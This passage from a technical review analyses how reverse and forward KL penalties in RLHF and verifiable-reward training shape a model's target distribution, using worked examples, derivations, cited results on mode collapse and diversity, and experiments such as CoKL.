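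When the reference model assigns two responses equal probability, their probability ratio in the target distribution depends only on the reward gap and grows exponentially with it. A gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response 2.7 times as likely at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the same gap makes it about 2.7 × 10^43 times as likely, so the other response would not appear in any realistic number of samples. This is a serious problem for RLHF because a reward model rarely gives two good stories the same score. With a small enough β, the target concentrates on the highest-scoring story even if people would barely notice the difference in quality.

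When two responses earn the same reward, the second term disappears, leaving the reference ratio unchanged at every β. The result also holds for groups of responses, such as all the correct proofs that use a particular method, provided every response in the groups earns the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed it in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. They started the policy from a uniform distribution, so any imbalance had to come from the penalty. The trained policy reproduced the reference model's 15-to-1 ratio between two correct answers.

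Inherited imbalances can be very large, because small differences per token add up over a long response. A total difference of 6 nats between two correct solutions makes one about 400 times as likely as the other, and no choice of β will narrow the gap.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, there is one value of β at which the two responses are equally likely, provided that the response with the higher reward is the one the reference model finds less likely:

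β = [R(y₂) − R(y₁)] / [ln π_ref(y₁) − ln π_ref(y₂)].

GX-Chen and colleagues tried this with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The formula gives β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In their simulation, the familiar response was more likely at β = 0.15, and the higher-scoring one was more likely at β = 0.10.

Such a balance is fragile. Suppose B in the three-response example earns 1.01 instead of 1. At β = 0.1, A is still 13.6 times as likely as B. At β = 0.001, B is about 1,470 times as likely as A. The two are equally likely only near β = 0.0037. A prompt with different rewards or reference probabilities would need a different value, so a single coefficient for the whole training set can't balance the responses to every prompt.

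### What the penalty can and cannot preserve

The penalty always prevents collapse in a formal sense. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every possible action a nonzero probability, so does the target. But that probability could be 10^−43, so the guarantee has little bearing on what appears in samples.

With a pass/fail reward, the penalty preserves the reference model's proportions among correct responses. If the reference model uses two correct methods equally often, so does the target. The claim by GX-Chen and colleagues that equal rewards usually lead to a single-mode target therefore depends on the reference model already heavily favouring one mode, an imbalance that the objective preserves.

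The target can also have lower entropy than the reference model while covering the correct responses better. In the example, entropy falls from 0.70 nats under the reference model to 0.23 at β = 0.1, mostly because C disappears. But B's probability rises from 2% to 6.3%, so a user who draws several samples is more likely to see it.

The target therefore can't lower pass@k on the training prompts. Any β above zero raises the probability of a correct response, unless that probability was already 0 or 1, and with independent samples this raises pass@k for every k. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which changes the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, but *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that under mild assumptions GRPO's success probability still converges to a value above the reference model's. Gai, Zeng and colleagues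 (2025) report in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* that models trained with reinforcement learning can fall below their base model on pass@k at large k. When the reward is pass/fail, the cause must be imperfect training or poor transfer to new prompts.

The penalty has no tendency to even out the correct responses, and can work against it. These are the scores of five policies in the example at β = 0.1:

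| Policy | Average reward | D(π‖π_ref), nats | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | 0.9999 | 1.138 | 0.886 |
| Always A | 1 | 1.204 | 0.880 |
| A and B equally often | 1 | 1.865 | 0.814 |
| Always B | 1 | 3.912 | 0.609 |
| Reference model | 0.32 | 0 | 0.320 |

Always answering A scores higher than splitting evenly between A and B. Both policies are always correct, but the even split has a larger penalty because it gives B 25 times as often as the reference model does.

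Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that the penalty fails more broadly. They group responses into strategies, assign each a fixed reward, and prove that the penalised optimum approaches a single strategy once the best strategy's reward lead is large enough relative to β. By the ratio formula, a strategy that the reference model uses 2% of the time will take up 99% of the target once its lead reaches 8.5 times β, which is only 0.0085 at β = 0.001.

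Whether this applies to pass/fail rewards depends on what training can distinguish. Suppose the reference model uses two strategies equally often, and one succeeds on 90% of attempts and the other on 60%. If training can separate good attempts from bad ones within each strategy, then at small β the target keeps the successes of both, in the ratio 90 to 60. If training can only raise or lower the probability of a whole strategy, the 0.3 gap in success rate acts like a difference in reward, and at β = 0.1 the better strategy becomes e^3, or about 20, times as likely as the other. The exact target corresponds to the first case. A real network shares parameters across responses and probably falls between the two.

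### Collapse that the target does not explain

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways fine-tuning can go wrong. The target distribution π* may poorly describe what developers want, or training may fail to reach it. Either problem could explain a model's loss of variety, but lowering D(π‖π*) further would help only if training had fallen short of the target.

In the table of scores, dropping B altogether lowers the objective by only 0.0065 at β = 0.1 and by 0.00006 at β = 0.001. Noise in the training signal can easily hide differences that small, which may explain why the second kind is common.

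The penalty does push B's probability back up to some extent. Suppose the policy now gives B a probability of 0.1% and A 99.9%. Subtracting β ln(π/π_ref) from the reward gives B an adjusted reward of 1.30 and A one of 0.88, so training would favour B. But at β = 0.001 the gap shrinks from 0.42 to 0.004. And at any β, the correction can happen only when the policy samples B, which is about once in a thousand responses.

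Without a penalty, a pass/fail objective does nothing to restore B, and the outcome depends on the training process. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) show in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that this process favours responses that are already common. In the example, a batch of 16 samples from the reference model would contain A about five times on average, while 72% of batches would contain no B. Every correct sample gets the same push, so A gains more in total. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, Lochab and colleagues found that GRPO collapsed onto one of them even when all three started out equally likely, and that chance differences in the early batches determined which one.

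*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a stronger result for GRPO and for REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. Without a KL penalty and with a small enough learning rate, the policy ends up giving a single good answer with probability 1. Reward maximisation can therefore cause collapse by itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about penalised training, where the KL term opposes the pressure towards collapse but needs careful tuning to contain it.

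Missing rewards can cause collapse even if the optimisation is perfect. Gai and colleagues analyse a setting in which developers sample responses from the base model once, give a reward of 1 to the correct ones they find, and give 0 to everything else. This creates a selection bias, because common correct responses are more likely to appear in the sample. With 16 samples in the example, the chance of finding A is 99.7% and the chance of finding B is 28%. If the samples include A but not B, the target at β = 0.1 gives B a probability of 0.0003%, down from 2% in the base model.

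Gai and colleagues also identify a reinforcement bias, in which likelier correct responses gain more probability. At β = 0.1, A gains 0.637 and B gains 0.042, a ratio of 15 to 1. But these gains are proportional to the starting probabilities, so the relative shares of the correct responses don't change, and neither does their measure of correct-solution diversity. In their setting, the loss of diversity comes mainly from the selection bias.

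An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell the two kinds of collapse apart. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They trained it with a KL penalty, using several random seeds and values of β from 0.001 to 0.03. All but one of the runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. GX-Chen and colleagues present the result as support for their theory, but the target keeps the base model's ratio of valid 1s to valid 2s. Complete collapse onto 1 therefore overshoots the target unless the base model almost never gave a valid 2, and a run that settles on 2 has reversed the ratio.

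Huang, Xu and Li report a more damaging failure in longer training, in which accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly. It occurred in models from two families, Qwen and Phi, under five training recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty. They attribute the drop to the loss of distinct reasoning strategies. The target distribution is more accurate than the reference model and doesn't change during training, so it can't explain a sudden fall in accuracy late in a run.

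## What the forward-KL penalty asks the model to become

Swapping the two models in the KL penalty changes the target distribution. Under the reverse-KL penalty, a response's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Under the forward-KL penalty, probability falls far more slowly as reward decreases, so poor responses keep a noticeable share of it unless β is very small.

### Deriving the target distribution

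For a single prompt, the objective is

J_fwd(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) ln[π_ref(y) / π(y)],

where both sums run over all possible responses. The penalty depends on the policy only through ln π(y), so the task is to maximise

Σ [ π(y) R(y) + β π_ref(y) ln π(y) ]

with probabilities that sum to one. A Lagrange multiplier, Λ, turns this constraint into a price for each unit of probability. At the optimum, a little extra probability must be worth the same on every response, because otherwise moving some from one response to another would raise the score. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) equal to Λ gives

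R(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = Λ,

and therefore

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)).

Λ has to exceed the highest reward, since probabilities can't be negative. When Λ is just above the highest reward, the formula's probabilities add up to far more than one. They shrink towards zero as Λ increases, so exactly one value of Λ makes them sum to one. GX-Chen and colleagues prove this for finite rewards, provided the reference model can produce at least one of the highest-scoring responses. Like Z in the reverse-KL target, Λ depends on every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real language model.

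Multiplying the optimality condition by π(y) and summing over responses shows that Λ equals β plus the target's average reward, R̄. The target is then

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × β / (β + R̄ − R(y)).

A response that scores 9β below the average keeps a tenth of its reference probability.

Every response that the reference model can produce keeps some probability. As π(y) shrinks, the term β π_ref(y)/π(y) grows without limit, so adding a little probability to that response eventually reduces the penalty by more than it lowers the expected reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every response keeps at least β/(1 + β) of its reference probability, or one eleventh at β = 0.1. The reverse-KL target also keeps every probability above zero, but its guaranteed minimum at the same β is only about 1/22,000 of the reference probability.

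### The example with three responses

In the earlier example, the reference model gives the correct responses A and B with probabilities 0.30 and 0.02, and the wrong response C with probability 0.68. The forward-KL penalty produces these targets:

| β | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | C under the reverse-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.530 | 0.035 | 0.434 | 0.439 |
| 0.3 | 0.766 | 0.051 | 0.183 | 0.070 |
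| 0.1 | 0.876 | 0.058 | 0.066 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.931 | 0.062 | 0.007 | below 10^−43 |

A is 15 times as likely as B in every row, as it was under the reverse-KL penalty. The forward-KL penalty doesn't raise the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one.

At β = 0.1, the target's entropy is 0.46 nats, twice that of the reverse-KL target. All the extra spread is on the wrong answer, and B is slightly less likely than before. The forward-KL target would score higher on an entropy-based measure of diversity, although a user drawing several samples from it would be less likely to see B.

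*SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) argues more generally that forward KL often moves probability to responses that earn no reward, and so does little for single-attempt accuracy. The example supports this at β = 0.1, but the problem shrinks with β. When β is small, C's probability is about 0.68 × β, which is less than 0.1% at β = 0.001.

Comparing the two directions at the same β is also misleading. With a pass/fail reward, both targets multiply the probability of every correct response by one factor and that of every wrong response by another, so the accuracy determines the whole distribution. The forward-KL target at β = 0.1 has an accuracy of 93.4%, and the reverse-KL penalty has exactly the same target at β = 0.293. For any one prompt, then, changing the direction has the same effect as changing β. The matching β depends on the reference model's accuracy on that prompt, so no single value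 gives an exact match across a training set. If that accuracy were 90% instead of 32%, the matching reverse-KL coefficient would be 0.40.

### When rewards are graded

The directions differ more when rewards take many values, as they do with a reward model. Under the forward-KL penalty,

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × [Λ − R(y₂)] / [Λ − R(y₁)].

Suppose a prompt has only two responses, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards 0.1 apart. At β = 0.1, the better response is 2.4 times as likely as the other under the forward-KL target, close to the 2.7 times under the reverse-KL target. At β = 0.001, the ratios are 200 and 2.7 × 10^43. The lower-scoring response would still appear about once in 200 samples under forward KL, so with a weak penalty and a reward model, the forward direction preserves alternatives.

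A small reward lead among the best responses can have the opposite effect, because 1/(Λ − R) is steep when R is close to Λ. If B earns 1.01 in the three-response example, it becomes as likely as A when β falls to 0.018 under the forward-KL penalty, but only when β falls to 0.0037 under the reverse-KL penalty. At β = 0.001, the reverse-KL penalty again favors B more strongly, making it about 1,470 times as likely as A, compared with 32 times under the forward-KL penalty.

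The forward-KL target can also concentrate on a single strategy. Suppose all responses that use the same strategy earn the same reward, the best strategy leads the next by ΔR, and the reference model uses the best one with probability ν. Λ exceeds the highest reward, so Λ − R is larger than ΔR for every other strategy, and the target gives those strategies a combined probability of less than β(1 − ν)/ΔR. If the best strategy has a probability of 2% under the reference model, it therefore reaches 99% under the target once its lead is about 98β, or 0.098 at β = 0.001. Under the reverse-KL penalty, the required lead is 8.5β. The concentration theorem of Huang, Xu and Li also applies to a penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL and described below.

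### Responses the reference model almost never gives

The forward-KL penalty averages over the reference model's responses, so a response that the reference model never gives adds nothing to it directly. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the target leaves out all such responses if none of them scores higher than the best response the reference model can produce. Otherwise, the best of them gets some probability only if its reward exceeds the Λ calculated from the other responses.

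At β = 0.1, Λ in the example is 1.034. A fourth response, D, with zero reference probability and a reward of 1.03 would get no probability in the target, although it scores higher than A and B. With a reward of 1.5, it would get 89% of the target's probability. If several such responses tied for the highest reward, the objective would not determine how to divide the probability among them. Under the reverse-KL penalty, D would get no probability at any reward.

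Language models give every response some probability, but very rare responses behave in nearly the same way. Suppose D is gibberish that the reference model produces once in a billion samples, and a faulty reward model scores it at 1.5. At β = 0.1, the forward-KL target still produces D 89% of the time, while the reverse-KL target produces it about once in two million samples. Under the reverse-KL penalty, D would need a reward of nearly 3 to become as likely as A and B together, and an even rarer response would need more. Under the forward-KL penalty, the reward a response needs hardly depends on how rare it is. Raising β to 1 makes D negligible (Λ is 1.57) but keeps far more of the ordinary wrong answers. This sensitivity to rare responses with mistakenly high rewards is a serious drawback in RLHF, where developers use the penalty mainly to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model.

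### Why training is not a forward-KL fit to the target

Training with the reverse-KL penalty fits the policy to its target by reverse KL, but GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training with the forward-KL penalty generally doesn't fit the policy to any target by forward KL.

Their proof compares gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the model. Suppose training minimised D(h‖π) for a fixed distribution h. The benefit of adding a little probability to y would be h(y)/π(y). In the penalised objective, the corresponding benefit is R(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y). The two can agree, apart from constants that don't affect training, only if

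h(y) is proportional to β π_ref(y) + [R(y) + c] π(y)

for some constant c. This h contains the current policy, so it changes at every step. The one exception is a reward that is the same for all responses, which leaves only the penalty.

The result means that known properties of forward-KL fitting may not carry over to training with a forward-KL penalty, particularly when the model falls short of its target. The target itself is unaffected, and a perfectly trained model would still reach it.

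GX-Chen and colleagues also describe a true forward-KL fit to the reverse-KL target as supervised fine-tuning on samples from that target. Sampling from the target directly is usually impossible, but methods that sample responses, keep the high-scoring ones and fine-tune on them can be seen as an approximation.

### Splitting the penalty into three parts

In the example, a policy that is always correct has an infinite forward-KL penalty because it never gives the wrong answer C, so it scores worse than the untrained reference model. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by researchers at Meituan and Nanyang Technological University, explains the problem by splitting the penalty into three parts.

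Let q be the probability that the reference model answers correctly, and z the probability that the policy does. Write π⁺ for the policy's distribution among correct responses and π⁻ for its distribution among wrong ones, with the same superscripts for the reference model. Then

D(π_ref‖π) = D(q‖z) + q D(π_ref⁺‖π⁺) + (1 − q) D(π_ref⁻‖π⁻).

D(q‖z) compares only the two models' accuracies, treating each response as either correct or wrong. The term with π⁺ measures changes in relative frequency among the correct responses, and the term with π⁻ does the same among the wrong ones.

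Suppose training has changed the policy's probabilities in the example to 0.90 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.09 for C. Accuracy has risen from 32% to 91%, but A is now 90 times as likely as B. The total divergence is 1.059 nats, of which 1.041 come from the change in accuracy and 0.019 from B's smaller share of the correct answers. The term for wrong responses is zero because C is the only one. Less than 2% of the penalty is for losing diversity among correct answers, and the rest is for answering correctly more often.

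The paper proves that this costs accuracy. For any given z, the policy does best by matching the reference model's proportions within each group, which makes the π⁺ and π⁻ terms zero. It then has to choose z to maximise z − β D(q‖z). The reward rises at a constant rate with z. The penalty's slope is zero at z = q and grows without limit as z approaches 1, so the best z lies strictly in between:

z = [1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βq)] / 2.

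For q = 0.32 and β = 0.1, this gives the 93.4% accuracy found earlier. The reverse-KL penalty has a similar decomposition and also stops short of perfect accuracy, with odds of a correct answer equal to e^(1/β) times the reference model's. By the theorem, both gaps are greater than zero, but at these values the forward-KL target is wrong 6.6% of the time and the reverse-KL target only 0.01% of the time.

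### Penalising only changes among correct responses

The proposed remedy, Correctness-Conditioned KL Regularization (CoKL), keeps only the divergence among correct responses, D(π_ref⁺‖π⁺). At every β, its target has perfect accuracy and the reference model's proportions among correct responses. In the example, that is 93.75% A, 6.25% B and no C, which is also the limit of the reverse-KL target as β approaches zero. CoKL therefore also preserves the 15-to-1 imbalance. But it lets developers penalise drift among correct responses as strongly as they like without lowering the target's accuracy. With the reverse-KL penalty, they can approach the same target only by making the penalty too weak to correct much drift.

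Before training, developers sample responses from the reference model and keep the correct ones. The CoKL loss raises the log-probability of these stored responses and lowers that of correct responses sampled from the current policy. When each response is equally common in both sets, the effects cancel on average. If a group of policy samples contains no correct response, only the increase for stored responses remains, which helps the policy recover its accuracy. For the smallest language model tested, 16% of groups had no correct response, compared with 3% for the largest.

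The first test used a small neural network choosing among 200 actions, 12 of them correct for each type of input. The reference network gave the correct actions a combined probability of about 10%, spread very unevenly among them. Among runs with about 96% accuracy, CoKL covered more of the correct actions than forward KL, reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon, and kept their proportions closer to the reference. All four exact targets preserve those proportions perfectly, so the difference must come from the limits of the shared network or from stopping after 1,000 steps.

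The second test measured how well models remembered mathematics while learning to chat. The CoKL paper reports results for three Qwen3 models, which the team trained first on mathematics and then on chat, scored by a reward model. During the chat stage, the penalties applied only to mathematics prompts, with the mathematics-trained model as the reference. Each cell gives average mathematics accuracy in per cent, then the chat reward:

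| Chat-stage training | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 / −12.9 | 58.6 / −8.9 | 69.8 / −5.1 |
| No penalty | 4.1 / 74.0 | 35.0 / 37.5 | 56.0 / 49.1 |
| Reverse KL | 34.4 / 61.1 | 41.2 / 38.3 | 23.6 / 37.3 |
| Forward KL | 35.8 / 67.6 | 52.1 / 36.6 | 62.3 / 50.0 |
| Forward imitation of correct responses | 36.8 / 69.3 | 52.2 / 36.7 | 62.2 / 51.1 |
| CoKL | 36.4 / 74.4 | 52.5 / 38.1 | 62.2 / 51.3 |

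CoKL and the full forward-KL penalty preserved mathematics accuracy almost equally well, differing by at most 0.7 points. CoKL's gain was mainly in chat, where it scored 6.9 points higher on the smallest model and 1 to 2 points higher on the others. Imitating the stored correct responses without the balancing term did nearly as well on the two larger models.

The 4B model did much worse at mathematics with the reverse-KL penalty than with no penalty, which is odd. The team had tuned the coefficients only on the 1.7B model, choosing 0.001 for reverse KL and 1 for forward KL, so the reverse-KL coefficient may have been a poor choice for the 4B model.

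These results provide little evidence about diversity, because the mathematics scores are averages over eight samples, with no pass@k and no count of different solutions. They also don't test the theorem about accuracy, which assumes that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts. In this experiment they don't, and a penalty on changes in mathematics accuracy might even have helped. The team tried adding one that applied only when accuracy fell below the reference model's, but it didn't consistently improve retention and it lowered the chat score at all three sizes.

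### The wider family of divergences

Both directions of KL belong to the f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) f(u), where u = π(y)/π_ref(y).

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u ln u gives the reverse KL divergence, and f(u) = −ln u gives the forward one. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, state the general target as

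π*(y) = π_ref(y) × (f′)⁻¹( (R(y) − λ)/β ),

where f′ is the derivative of f, (f′)⁻¹ is its inverse function, and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula requires the reference model to give every response some probability, and f′ to be invertible and undefined at zero. Pure chi-squared divergence fails the last condition.

Wang and colleagues had derived the same result for preference training in 2023. They also give a version that leaves λ out and divides by a normalising constant instead, but it works only for reverse KL. For forward KL with positive rewards, it would make better responses less likely.

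The α-divergences connect the two directions, with reverse KL at α = 0 and forward KL at α = 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. These are their targets in the three-response example:

| Divergence | π*(y)/π_ref(y) | C at β = 0.1 | C at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | e^((R − λ)/β) | 0.0001 | 8 × 10^−44 |
| Jensen–Shannon (rescaled) | 1 / (2e^((λ − R)/2β) − 1) | 0.0035 | 1 × 10^−22 |
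| α = 0.5 | (1 + (λ − R)/2β)^−2 | 0.022 | 0.00027 |
| Forward KL | β/(λ − R) | 0.066 | 0.0068 |

As β shrinks, the probability of a wrong answer falls exponentially under reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon, in proportion to β² at α = 0.5, and in proportion to β under forward KL. The Jensen–Shannon row uses a version rescaled to penalise small changes as strongly as KL does. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, C has a probability of 0.00002 at β = 0.1, which is lower than under reverse KL, so an "intermediate" divergence can have a more extreme target if its scale is different.

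The general formula also extends DPO. Solving it for the reward gives R(y) = β f′(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ, and λ cancels just as Z does in ordinary DPO. Wang and colleagues therefore replace ln u in the DPO loss, where u is the ratio of policy to reference probability, with f′(u), which is −1/u for forward KL.

With a pass/fail reward, A remains 15 times as likely as B in every row of the table. The general target multiplies a response's reference probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so no divergence in this family can change the proportions among equally rewarded answers. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recommend forward KL and Jensen–Shannon for RLVR because they are mass-covering. If these divergences do preserve more correct solutions at the same accuracy on the training prompts, the cause must be how training approaches the target.

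## Mode seeking and mass covering: when the textbook account applies

The usual case for a forward-KL penalty is an argument in four steps:

1. Reverse KL is mode seeking, so a distribution fitted with it settles on one peak of the distribution it should match. Forward KL is mass covering, so the fit spreads over every peak.
2. RLHF uses a reverse-KL penalty.
3. RLHF therefore makes a model's responses less diverse.
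4. A forward-KL penalty would therefore keep them diverse.

Wang and colleagues make this argument under the heading "Optimizing for reverse KL hurts diversity", though they call it only a plausible explanation of mode collapse. Li and colleagues go further and call reverse KL a primary cause of diversity collapse in RLVR. They recommend forward KL because it keeps training the policy on what the reference model had already learned. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeat the account as settled.

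GX-Chen and colleagues dispute it. They accept the first step only for models too simple to match their target, and argue that coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. The experiments by Li and colleagues also cast doubt on it. Pass@k fell in models trained with no KL term, so the reverse-KL penalty can't be the only cause.

### Fitting one Gaussian to two peaks

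The first step comes from examples such as fitting a single Gaussian (bell curve), q, to a target p that is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −3 and 3.

Minimising the forward divergence, D(p‖q), means maximising the average of ln q(x) over draws from p. When q is Gaussian, ln q(x) is a quadratic function of x, so only the mean and variance of p matter, and the best q has the same mean and variance. The mean is 0 and the variance is 10, of which 1 comes from the spread within each peak and 3² = 9 from the distance between each peak and the mean.

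The q that minimises the reverse divergence, D(q‖p), has no such formula. Found numerically, it sits almost exactly on one peak, with a mean near 3 or −3 and a variance slightly above 1. Around that peak p is about half of q, so the divergence is close to ln 2, and missing the other peak adds nothing to it.

| Fitted distribution q | D(p‖q), nats | D(q‖p), nats |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
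| Mean 3, variance 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |
| Both peaks (q = p) | 0 | 0 |

The forward fit covers both peaks but also fills the gap between them. About 25% of its draws fall between −1 and 1, where the target puts only 2% of its probability. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, call this behaviour mean-seeking and consider it a fault, because the average of several good responses need not be good. So even in the textbook case, some of the variety that forward KL adds comes from draws the target would rarely produce.

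### A model that can represent both peaks

In the last row of the table, q can be a mixture of two Gaussians. Both divergences are then zero at q = p, so both directions have the same best fit. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a model with a separate adjustable probability for each outcome. It recovered both peaks under either direction, while a single Gaussian showed the textbook contrast between mode seeking and mass covering.

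A language model is much closer to the flexible model, since it can give many distinct answers to one prompt, but it may not be able to represent its target exactly. Suppose two opening sentences are equally likely under the reference model, and one leads to a correct proof 90% of the time and the other 10%. With a pass/fail reward and a small β, the target makes the first opening nine times as likely as the second. To match it, the network has to estimate those success rates before writing the proof. Ji and colleagues treat such a gap between model and target as the realistic case, and Wang and colleagues expect the choice of divergence to matter most when the model is "under-specified". So the textbook contrast still applies to any part of the target the network can't represent. The Gaussian example exaggerates the contrast, because one Gaussian can't represent two separate peaks.

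### Three comparisons with the same two names

The literature uses "forward" and "reverse" for three different comparisons:

| What the policy is compared with | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| The reference model, π_ref | The alternative penalty | The standard penalty |
| The target distribution, π* | Imitating samples from the target | Reward training with the standard penalty |
| A dataset or a teacher model | SFT | Distillation on the student's own responses |

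Step 3 fails if p in the Gaussian example stands for the reference model. The policy usually starts as an exact copy of that model, so the penalty starts at zero. Minimising the penalty alone would leave the policy unchanged, with every mode intact. The reward moves the policy away from the reference model, and the penalty counteracts that movement.

Mode seeking is more relevant if p stands for the target, because training with the standard penalty minimises D(π‖π*). But step 4 then fails, because swapping the penalty changes the target without turning the training into a forward-KL fit, as GX-Chen and colleagues proved.

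Li and colleagues conflate these comparisons when they write that mode seeking theoretically forces the policy onto a single high-probability solution. But with a pass/fail reward, the reverse-KL target keeps all correct solutions in their original proportions. Step 2 also fails for many RLVR recipes because they set β to zero, which removes the KL penalty. The RLHF Book points out that reward training is a reverse-KL minimisation only when it includes that penalty.

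The names can be confusing, since DPO has been called both a reverse-KL and a forward-KL method. Wang and colleagues call it reverse-KL because its derivation starts from a reverse-KL penalty, and they worry that it narrows the outputs. Ji and colleagues call it forward-KL because of its loss, a cross-entropy between people's recorded preferences and those the policy implies, which they show corresponds to minimising D(π*‖π). They worry that DPO spreads the outputs too widely. Their own method draws several responses from the SFT model and reweights them to estimate the reverse divergence from the target. They also state that a model with unlimited capacity would reach the same optimum under either loss.

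A useful check on the textbook account is to compare methods that use the same KL direction. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compares GRPO with self-distillation, in which the student learns by reverse KL to match a copy of the model that has seen one correct answer. Both methods also had a KL penalty against the reference model. In a simulation with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions, GRPO covered both regions at every β above zero, while self-distillation collapsed onto one at every β.

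They attribute the difference to the targets. A pass/fail reward gives all correct answers the same score, while the teacher assigns higher probability to answers that resemble the one it has seen, which is usually a common one. The same pattern appeared when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs. Self-distillation did well on the first attempt, but extra attempts solved few new problems. It also failed completely on graphs where some of the usual routes were blocked. So two methods that both use reverse KL can differ greatly in diversity.

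### Losing a mode during training

The best defence of the textbook account is that real training never reaches the optimum. Reinforcement learning samples from the policy, so a mode that the policy never samples contributes no training signal, even if the model could represent it.

Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, found this kind of collapse in a model that could represent every peak. The target was again two Gaussians, one with a third of the probability. They minimised reverse KL using only the model's own samples. A normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes simple noise into a flexible distribution, covered both peaks when each was 2.5 units from the centre, but at 3.1 units it could miss one.

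They also studied a model made of two Gaussians, which collapsed in two ways. Both components could move to the same peak, or one component could settle on a peak while the other's weight fell to zero. With the weights fixed, they found that collapsed solutions were unstable when the peaks were closer than a critical distance, so training moved away from them. When the peaks were farther apart, a stable collapsed solution appeared, and the starting point determined whether training ended there.

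A wide starting distribution may not prevent mode collapse. Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié (2026), in *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse*, repeated the experiment in 512 dimensions, with 80% of the target's probability on one peak. They started one run with Gaussians wide enough to overlap both peaks, but the Gaussians still ended up on the same peak. Training succeeded when they first fitted a flattened version of the target and then sharpened it gradually, but the collapse returned if they sharpened it too quickly.

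These results weaken the claim that the direction does not matter when the model is flexible. They are less informative about fine-tuning, because the Gaussians started at random positions, while a fine-tuned policy starts as the reference model, which already produces the common correct answers.

Training can still favour the commonest of them. In the running example, the reference model gives the correct answers A and B with probabilities 0.30 and 0.02, and the wrong answer C with 0.68. Suppose the model has one adjustable score per response and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, as language models do for tokens. A gradient step on the expected reward changes each score in proportion to

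π(y) × (R(y) − average reward).

That is 0.30 × 0.68 for A and 0.02 × 0.68 for B. A's score rises 15 times as much, so A becomes more than 15 times as likely as B. The penalty has no effect at first, because the policy still equals the reference model. It later brings the ratio back to 15, but a run that stops early can favour A more strongly than either the reference model or the target does. Nicolicioiu and colleagues make the same distinction when they say that on-policy methods (those that train on the policy's own samples) seek modes because of how they optimise.

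The two penalties also differ in how strongly they restore a lost answer. In the same model, the forward-KL penalty pushes B's score up by

β × [π_ref(B) − π(B)],

and the reverse-KL penalty by

β × π(B) × [ln(π_ref(B)/π(B)) + D(π‖π_ref)].

As the policy's probability of B approaches zero, the forward push approaches 0.02β and the reverse push approaches zero. If the policy gives B a probability of 0.01% and A nearly all the rest, the forward push is about 31 times as strong at the same β. If B's probability is one in a million, the forward push is about 1,800 times as strong. The textbook account is most defensible as a claim about this difference during training, since both targets have the same ratio of B to A.

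The forward push doesn't depend on whether a response is correct, however. If C has also nearly disappeared, the penalty pushes it up with a strength of 0.68β, 34 times the push on B. A real network shares parameters across responses, so training on one answer can raise or lower the probability of another.

### Forgetting under SFT and reinforcement learning

Experiments in 2025 found that models retained old skills better under reinforcement learning than under SFT, the opposite of what the textbook account suggests. On that account, SFT should preserve existing skills because it is a forward-KL fit, while reinforcement learning should concentrate on the new task and lose the rest.

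Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on one task at a time and measured how much accuracy they lost on others, including mathematics and safety tests. The training tasks were instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). For SFT they used correct responses from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO with a pass/fail reward and β = 0.05. The table gives percentage points, and a negative loss is a small improvement:

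| Model and training task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
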